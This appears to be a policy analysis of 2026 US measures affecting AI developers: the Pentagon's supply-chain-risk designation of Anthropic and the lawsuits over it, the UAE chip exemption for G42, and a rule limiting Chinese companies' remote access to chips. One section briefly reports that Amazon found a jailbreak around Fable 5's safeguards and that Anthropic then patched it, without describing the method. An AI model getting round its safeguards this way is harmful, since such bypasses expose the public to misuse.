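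On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department. He also mentioned using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to get Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told all agencies to stop using its technology, with six months for departments that needed time to replace it. About an hour later Hegseth posted a message accusing the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and promising the military a "more patriotic service".

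### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws that Congress wrote mainly to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the government had never publicly used the second of these laws, § 4713, and had used the wider act that contains it only once, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and it won one case and lost the other.

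| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing |

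The San Francisco case centred on a four-page memo in which Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Lin found that it could do neither. Once a model is on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot reach it or see what users ask it, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They relied instead on a loss of trust, citing Anthropic's hostile statements to the press. Lin held that the law covers covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms, that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and that it should have given the company notice and a chance to reply.

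The Washington court read the statute before it more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law-firm analysis, explains that the majority did not require malice, because it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that lives might depend on its cooperation. The majority also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

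The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains how one court could reject one designation while another upheld the other, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain*, the Washington majority found that the designation it reviewed resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection to the company's advocacy.

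Even on the majority's account, Anthropic lost its place as a supplier because of something close to a safety decision. It had tested Claude, judged it too unreliable for a lethal task and refused to sell it for that purpose. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Limits on dangerous uses may therefore count against a developer, at least when it sells to the military.

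On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

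The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These restrictions are broader than the two in the court record. He may have meant the commercial terms that apply to defence contractors as ordinary customers.

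### Whether the ban could have reached chips and cloud services

Hegseth's post of 27 February forbade any contractor, supplier or partner of the US military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", starting at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Amazon and Google also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and each owned at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock when the company filed its brief in April. Taken literally, the order would have made all three companies, and any chip maker with military sales, choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic as customers.

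Hegseth's wording was in one respect harsher than placement on the Entity List, which still allowed Zhipu to rent chips. Most cloud companies large enough to serve Anthropic do business with the US military.

The order had no legal basis. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the lawyers would not agree to let the court block it. Judge Lin pointed out that the department could have enforced the ban without a statute, by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. The order stood for four weeks, until her first ruling.

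The formal designations are much narrower. They bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work but not from selling to Anthropic. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors may still use Claude in their other business. Amazon can therefore rent chips to Anthropic and also serve the military, provided it keeps Claude out of its military work.

No cloud or chip supplier appears to have cut Anthropic off. The harm Lin described came from customers. Defence contractors began looking for substitutes, one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. Amazon evidently kept working with the company, since it was testing Anthropic's newest public model in June.

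This is only modest reassurance for other developers. Four weeks was a short time, and Amazon and Google had large stakes in Anthropic to protect, so they had strong reasons to wait for the courts. A small developer whose suppliers own no shares in it might have lost its computing power before a judge ruled.

### The June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected partners its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic briefed senior officials first, and the National Security Agency reportedly started using the model that month, while the Pentagon was still defending the designations in court. Fable 5, released in June, is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use.

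In mid-June the government announced that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of both models by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for its customers, including Americans, probably because it could not quickly establish who was a foreign national.

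Anthropic said that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that similar ones existed for other publicly available models. It nevertheless built a new safeguard against the weaknesses Amazon had reported. In the last week of June Commerce let it release Mythos 5 to government-approved organisations, and on 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

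Restricting access by nationality was a poor match for the danger, since Americans can misuse a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can. Commerce probably chose nationality because export control was the power it had. But officials restricted the models because a safeguard had failed, and they lifted the restrictions after the developer repaired it. Under the chip rules, by contrast, no developer has gained or lost access because of how well it limits its models' dangerous behaviour.

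In June, the US government therefore came closer than it ever had to judging a developer by its safety record, but it improvised the process. Lutnick spoke of approval without naming a standard that another developer could prepare to meet, and the order stopped everyone's access during a review that Anthropic could not have planned for.

### Political motives and security motives

The press quickly asked whether the June order was another punishment. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, reported that the order had surprised analysts and technology experts. The question is fair after February, but the evidence about the two episodes differs.

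The breadth of the February measures is better evidence of motive than the insults, since politicians also insult companies they have good reasons to drop. A department that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose. Cancelling the contracts would have addressed most of the worry that Claude would fail in battle. The government argued that this would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work, though Michael's memo had not raised the point and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could handle it. A fear about weapons systems also does not explain why the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor had to give up unrelated business with Anthropic.

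The order of events also counts against the security explanation. Michael wrote his risk memo on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the result. The department's rules assign that assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it himself. Lin found no earlier documented supply-chain concern about Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

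The government answered that continued talks showed its concern was the contract, not Anthropic's opinions. This argument has some merit, since Hegseth had offered to drop his threat if the company signed, so its refusal evidently mattered. But the offer is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage because, as Anthropic argued, a real saboteur would have accepted the terms quietly. It is more consistent with the Washington majority's narrower worry that a product might refuse to do its job.

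A developer that refused the clause without any public criticism would make a useful comparison, but Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised its concerns. The nearest case is OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon agreement at about the time of the ban. If the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI the limits it refused to accept from Anthropic, political favour would be the obvious explanation. Amodei told his staff that Anthropic was suffering partly for not supporting Trump, but in the same message he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". If he was right about the safeguards, OpenAI had conceded the point that Anthropic would not, and there is less need for politics to explain why the two companies were treated differently.

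The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not the attempt to stop everyone else from buying it. The wish to punish a critic explains that much better. The political issue was Anthropic's public opposition to the administration on AI more than party membership, though Trump and Hegseth described that opposition as left-wing ideology.

The security explanation is much stronger for the June restrictions. An outside company had reported a specific flaw, the government acted on it, and the restrictions ended within weeks of the repair. Anthropic was also not the only developer under pressure, since the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners because of the model's abilities. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but Fable 5 was already in public use and had a reported flaw, while GPT-5.6 had not yet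 been released.

The best evidence of a political motive for the June order would be proof of Anthropic's statement that other public models had similar jailbreaks. If officials knew of comparable flaws in a competitor's model and left it alone, the order would look selective. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that statement, and the same jailbreak is more serious in a model that can break into computer systems than in a weaker one.

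### Anthropic's absence from the UAE list

In July 2026, soon after the June restrictions ended, the US government named the American companies that could receive advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates without a licence. Anthropic was not among them. The timing suggests a possible link to the restrictions, but officials do not appear to have given a reason for the omission. Other American AI developers are also missing from the list, and companies may apply to be added.

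The omission is therefore weak evidence of political exclusion. Anthropic may not have applied, since a developer that rents most of its computing power has less need than a cloud company to import chips in its own name. The evidence would be stronger if officials refused an application from Anthropic while accepting one from a competitor with similar plans and security.

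## The United Arab Emirates' licence-free access

In July 2026 BIS issued a rule for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) alone. It allowed the country's government and ten named companies to receive advanced AI chips there in any quantity without a licence. Most of the reasons BIS gave were about what the UAE had done for the United States.

### From restriction to partnership

The UAE came under the chip controls in October 2023 because it was in group D:4. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis by the European Council on Foreign Relations, US officials feared that chips would reach China because the UAE and Saudi Arabia had close ties with Chinese technology companies. The controls halted or delayed large projects in the Gulf, and Chinese suppliers offered AI platforms there with few conditions.

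Much of the concern was about G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Late in 2023 G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and it then sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after consulting the US and UAE governments, and the Biden administration licensed Microsoft to ship chips to its own data centres in the UAE. G42 seems to have improved its position in those years partly by reducing its ties to China.

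During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. It included a data centre of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, as part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The White House said the UAE had also committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", The Cipher Brief reported.

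Press reports at the time put the planned imports at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If these were all B200s, a year's supply would have equalled about 1.1 million H100s, compared with the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap of 50,000 over three years. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* concludes that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the rule would have allowed.

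The framework did not remove the licence requirement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

### The list of approved recipients

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from two of the D lists and added it to the close partners in group A:5. Companies in the other A:5 countries can generally buy AI chips without a licence, but *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register) keeps the licence requirement for the UAE as a whole and exempts only the recipients named in a new supplement to the regulations.

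The same list determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that lets trusted buyers receive some military items and other sensitive goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
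| G42 and its cloud business Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list |

Chips can be exported without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Oracle can therefore install 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, while the state oil company ADNOC needs one for even 100. The headquarters test still applies, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai needs a licence, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains.

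BIS did not say how it chose the eight American companies, and it did not mention their security records. Several already had projects in the UAE. Anthropic and the American neoclouds are not among the eight, whose exemption has no expiry date.

BIS continued to control exports of the most powerful chips to the UAE through the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it was refusing to enforce almost everywhere else. When it rescinded the rule in November 2026, it gave the UAE its own licence requirement, again with an exception for pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

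BIS expected the July rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and estimated the paperwork savings at $950. But a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and each application gave officials a chance to set conditions.

### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 received their exemption for 270 days. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that they will have to apply to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Under the regulation itself, however, the exemption expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 might need BIS to act even if it becomes a U.S. company.

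BIS did not define a "U.S. company", and export-control lawyers had never seen such a condition, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans or put its most sensitive business under a separate board that Americans control. Registration alone would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge and would not change G42's ultimate parent under the headquarters test. Emirati officials have told Washington that American investors would own most of the company, people familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times republished as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

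G42 would lose one of its selling points in a sale. The company offers governments "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that stays under their own legal and political control, whereas US investigators with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep G42's present status than to restructure the company.

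If G42 became an American company, Washington would gain some control over it. G42 would have to follow the rules that bind US persons wherever they work, and US officials could oversee it more closely. However, BIS cannot put an American company on the Entity List, so it could list G42's Emirati subsidiaries but not G42 itself.

The condition is unusual because it gives a company a reason to change its affiliation. G42 can keep its access by becoming an American company or by passing a review. It would not have to change its servers, guards or customers when it became American.

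### Alignment, money and security

BIS gave reasons of political alignment, beginning with decades of joint work against Iran and its allies. It then cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the Biden administration granted in September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

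Other reasons were commercial. BIS called the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure appears to be pledged investment, since the UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion and Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) describes the trillion as pledged.

On security, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and noted that it has an export control officer stationed there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cites the country's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". BIS gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions. Its security reasons concern the Emirati government, and it offered no assessment of G42.

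Most of these reasons already applied in November 2025, when G42 still needed a licence. The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner for more than a year, and it had made its investment pledge and its promises about diversion. The main change since then was the war. Emirati officials had lobbied for better treatment since the Biden administration, and when they tried the White House again after the war began, they found it more receptive. An American official told the Journal that the UAE's decision to fight had shown it to be a reliable ally.

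BIS's rule also weakens the security explanation. If the UAE's controls were as good as those of other A:5 countries, BIS would have had little need to keep a licence requirement for everyone it did not name.

The UAE is the only A:5 country that belongs to none of the multilateral export-control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. In these regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments agree on which goods to control and exchange information about suspicious buyers. Emirati officials cited India, which became a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and later got better trade treatment. But India had joined three of the four regimes by the time BIS put it in A:5 in 2018. Membership commits a government to a common list of goods, though it is imperfect evidence of good controls, since Russia belongs to Wassenaar.

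### The test for new applicants

Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. BIS wrote that it would weigh US national security and foreign policy interests, "including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record". Compliance is a matter of conduct, which a company can improve, but foreign policy interests could still outweigh its record.

BIS set out the test in its paragraph on Strategic Trade Authorization and did not repeat it in the paragraph on AI chips. Law firms, including one whose summary appears on Mondaq, have still read it as covering both. BIS also did not say what an application should contain. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* suggests submitting documents on the applicant's compliance programme, corporate structure and plans for the goods. The Diffusion Rule had given applicants a much clearer standard.

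The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which reviews ordinary chip licences, has no stated role in the decision. An Emirati start-up may find the process quick, but it cannot know beforehand what would be enough for approval.

G42, Core42 and the eight American companies joined the list without going through this published test. BIS may have reviewed them privately, and G42's earlier licences had already required it to meet security conditions. Still, a small Emirati company with a clean record has to make a case that BIS did not ask the American companies to make in public.

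### G42's record and the security of its data centres

Commerce Department staff recommended in 2025 against easing controls on the UAE, according to a Russian-language summary on Mail.ru of a *Politico* article. They warned that G42 relied on unsecured systems that outsiders could enter, and that it used Huawei equipment and services. They also warned that some executives at G42's partner companies had worked for, invested in or done business with Chinese technology companies. Kessler, the head of BIS, and other senior officials reportedly disregarded the warnings.

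A more serious allegation is that G42 supplied technology that reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to Middle East Eye. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the events came before G42 promised to remove Chinese hardware. If the report is true, G42 did something much like what BIS accused Zhipu of doing, and Zhipu is on the Entity List. US officials could fairly reply that G42 changed its conduct and Zhipu did not, but the staff warnings of 2025 suggest that G42 had not finished changing.

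Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, criticise the rule for removing the conditions of earlier licences, which required security measures and limited Chinese customers' remote access to data centres in the UAE. They argue that Washington now has less legal authority to protect the weights of American models there, and they found no new security commitment from the UAE. Since their article appeared, BIS has restricted large-scale renting to Chinese companies worldwide. The UAE list does not override this restriction, because it is an end-use control, so it should fill part of the gap left by the removed conditions.

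Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran, but that this did not show it could keep a data centre secure. The war has made the question more pressing, since strikes hit two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE in March 2026. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

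Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees with the critics. He called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Some Emirati companies have built detailed compliance systems to meet the terms of earlier licences, according to Morgan Lewis. They have good reason to keep those systems while Washington can still end the exemption. A deadline nine months away may keep G42 compliant almost as well as a licence condition would.

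BIS would have to detect any misuse of chips by G42. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress on 14 July, the day the rule was published, that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin", with 25 officials posted overseas to cover the whole world. In December, anonymous officials alleged in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* that Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had obstructed investigations of companies suspected of selling chips to China. A spokesman for Lutnick called any claim that he interfered in cases "completely false". The companies discussed included Megaspeed, and the allegations concern enforcement in general more than the UAE.

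### The World Liberty investment

Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump's financial disclosures for 2025 show $263 million from the sale. MGX later used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

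Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a hearing that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Lutnick for any analysis his department had done of the security risks. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the explanation that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children.

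Kessler told the hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives, and called the rule "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had held such conversations.

The evidence for a corrupt motive is a large payment followed by large favours, but no public document connects them. The war explains the timing of the July rule better than the payment does, since the UAE made its investment 18 months earlier and still needed licences at the end of 2025. The investment came closer to the May 2025 framework, so suspicion about the framework is more reasonable. Suspicion about MGX is also reasonable, because BIS promised the fund favourable treatment in a single sentence and gave no military, commercial or security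 reason for it.

If the critics are right, the UAE's licence-free access depended on one family's business with another. No published criterion covers such business, and an ordinary applicant could not meet this condition through good conduct or even by coming from an allied country.

### Israel and Saudi Arabia

Israel fought in the same war but, like Saudi Arabia, is still outside A:5. A:5 membership matters a good deal for military items but is a poor predictor of who can get AI chips.

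| | UAE | Israel | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country group A:5 | Yes | No | No |
| Member of a multilateral export-control regime | No | No | No |
| Ordinary local company buying H100s | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Microsoft buying H100s for a site there | No licence | No licence | Licence |

BIS exempts countries in group A:6, including Israel, from the chip licence requirement for D:4 countries. An unknown Israeli start-up with no Chinese parent can therefore buy H100s more easily than an unknown Emirati one. Being outside A:5 mainly hurts Israel's chip designers, through the foundry rule.

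Saudi Arabia is the better comparison for the UAE. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that it would supply 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, and that November Humain received the same authorisation as G42, under the same conditions. In the same month, Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to invest in the United States to nearly $1 trillion, and Trump named it a major non-NATO ally. Eight months later, G42 could buy chips without a licence, but Humain still needed one.

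Neither money nor a formal alliance was enough to secure licence-free access, and there is no public evidence that G42's security improved over those months while Humain's did not. The most likely explanation is the UAE's part in the war, although G42 also had a longer history of working with Microsoft and US officials. Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar terms, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template.

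### Joining, complying and threats

The American AI Exports Program is one of two schemes the Trump administration has set up for governments and companies to join. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, software and services to foreign buyers. According to Morgan Lewis, the order requires participants to comply with export controls, so joining does not replace a licence. Joining may win a buyer some goodwill from the officials who decide on licences, but outsiders cannot see whether it does.

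Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a partnership to secure the supply of minerals, energy and chips for AI. Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026. Signing has not led to consistent treatment. In November, Singapore came under a new licence requirement and Israeli chip designers lost some of their options, while Washington approved Qatar's large order. The UAE gained its new status six months after signing. BIS gave many reasons for that decision but did not mention Pax Silica, which it could easily have included.

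In August 2025 Trump also threatened new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered unfair to American technology companies. BIS does not appear to have turned the threat over chips into a rule. Britain, France, Italy and Spain all taxed digital services at the time, and companies there still need no licence for AI chips. Canada dropped its digital tax to restart trade talks, but it did so two months before the threat.

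The threat could influence a government even if it never becomes a rule, because ministers planning data centres have to consider whether Trump means it. A French cloud company could do nothing to protect itself, however well it guarded its chips, because only the French parliament can repeal the tax.

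## The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends the headquarters test from companies that buy chips to companies that use them over a network. The UAE's approved companies can receive chips without a licence, but under the rule they need one to rent more than a modest number of those chips to Chinese customers. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to five more countries, rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves some chip designers with fewer options.

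BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it. The text refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order led BIS to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but the chips are the same.

### How the data-centre control works

The control, in new section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to hardware, not directly to the rental. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip, or a server containing one, if it knows the chip is for a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. BIS uses the headquarters test to decide which companies count, so the control also covers access by Russian and Iranian companies.

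An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11.98 million and a 758th exceeds the limit. National Law Review gives equivalents for newer Nvidia hardware, including 334 B200s or four GB300 racks. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary company in most countries buy each year without a licence.

The limit is also low compared with the largest training runs. At full speed, 757 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. But DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same arithmetic speed. That run would have taken about five months on 757 H100s. A Chinese developer can therefore train a good model by 2024 standards while staying under the limit, but not a leading model in 2026.

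The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. An operator with 50,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without a licence under this control. If it rents 100 chips to each of ten Chinese companies, it appears to need a licence, because BIS adds together the access of all such companies.

BIS also counts computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, this includes renting to a non-Chinese customer that trains a model for a Chinese company, helps to train such a model, or supplies models to a Chinese company. Read literally, the last category could be broad enough to cover a French developer that rents chips in Frankfurt and sells its model to a Chinese carmaker. BIS may not have meant to go that far, but a cautious data centre operator will want to ask the developer who its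 customers are.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a tenant's chips over several "linked data centers", because BIS counts these sites together. Sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, through a physical or digital link. Large cloud services commonly work this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and expects the threshold and the practice of counting linked sites together to be important subjects for public comment.

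### Who has to know what

Under the EAR, a seller's "knowledge" of a restricted use includes awareness of a high probability that it will occur. BIS expects a seller to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

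This question goes further than the original headquarters test. A developer that moves from Beijing to Singapore may no longer have a Chinese parent, but a seller now has to find out whether people in China still control it. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the restriction through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If so, the test would depend more on who can give a company orders. That is a better measure of the danger BIS describes than a registered address, but it is much harder for a server seller to check.

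The control also continues after the sale. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. The owner or operator must apply for it, even if it had no part in importing the chips. A seller that ships without a licence must therefore warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

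BIS closed another possible gap involving foreign-made servers. The EAR normally exempts a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts, but companies cannot use that exemption if they know the server is for a restricted data centre.

Data centres that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This seems to mean that BIS would make it harder for the operator to buy more chips. An ordinary application can take 90 days or longer, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. The legal basis of the deadline is also unclear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law-firm analysis, points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

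### A Malaysian operator with one Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company has 4,000 H100s in Johor, which it bought lawfully in 2025. Its only Chinese customer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer, and its other customers are Malaysian and Japanese.

| What the tenant uses | TPP | Does the operator need a licence under the new control? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s in Johor | 9.5 million | No |
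| 1,000 H100s in Johor, from December 2026 | 15.8 million | Yes, before the rental passes the limit |
| 1,000 H100s in Johor, since 2025 | 15.8 million | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
| 600 in Johor and 300 at a linked site in Kuala Lumpur | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 600 in Johor, plus 300 there through a Singaporean firm that trains models for it | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 1,000 in Johor, used only to recommend products to shoppers | 15.8 million | No, if BIS receives a report on the arrangement |

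As BIS reads it, the 2023 headquarters test also sets a limit of half a data centre's computing power, or 2,000 chips in this case. In a small data centre, half may be far below the new threshold of 12 million. A Chinese tenant using 60 of 100 chips would fall under BIS's reading of the 2023 test, although its total is less than a tenth of the new threshold.

If the Malaysian company then orders 500 more H100s, its supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, whoever the tenants are. The supplier also has to ask for the company's customer checks. Ending the contract with the Chinese tenant would settle the question about end use and might help the application, but the order would still need a licence.

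### American data centres at home and abroad

The control does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that the EAR defines a transfer as a change within a foreign country, and that BIS refers throughout to foreign data centres. The rule would therefore not require a licence for a Beijing developer to rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia.

US officials can reach a data centre in Virginia with a warrant and have more ways to make it drop a tenant, which is a reason to treat it differently from one abroad. But the developer could take home the weights of a model trained in Virginia as easily as those of one trained in Johor, and BIS removed its unenforced control on exporting model weights in the same rule. If the concern is what the Chinese military might do with the finished model, the location of the chips matters less than the rule implies.

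The control covers American companies' data centres abroad, since WilmerHale finds no exception for them. The Information had reported that BIS would exempt US-operated data centres that blocked users in embargoed countries, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The final rule instead exempts American-owned companies from the five-country licence requirement without making them block anyone, but applies the same rental limit to them as to everyone else.

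| Data centre | To receive H100s for customers who are not Chinese | To rent more than 757 H100s to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, any operator | No export | Outside the rule |
| Frankfurt, German operator | No licence | Licence |
| Johor, Microsoft | No licence, if the seller reports | Licence |
| Johor, Malaysian operator | Licence | Licence |
| Abu Dhabi, G42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Licence |

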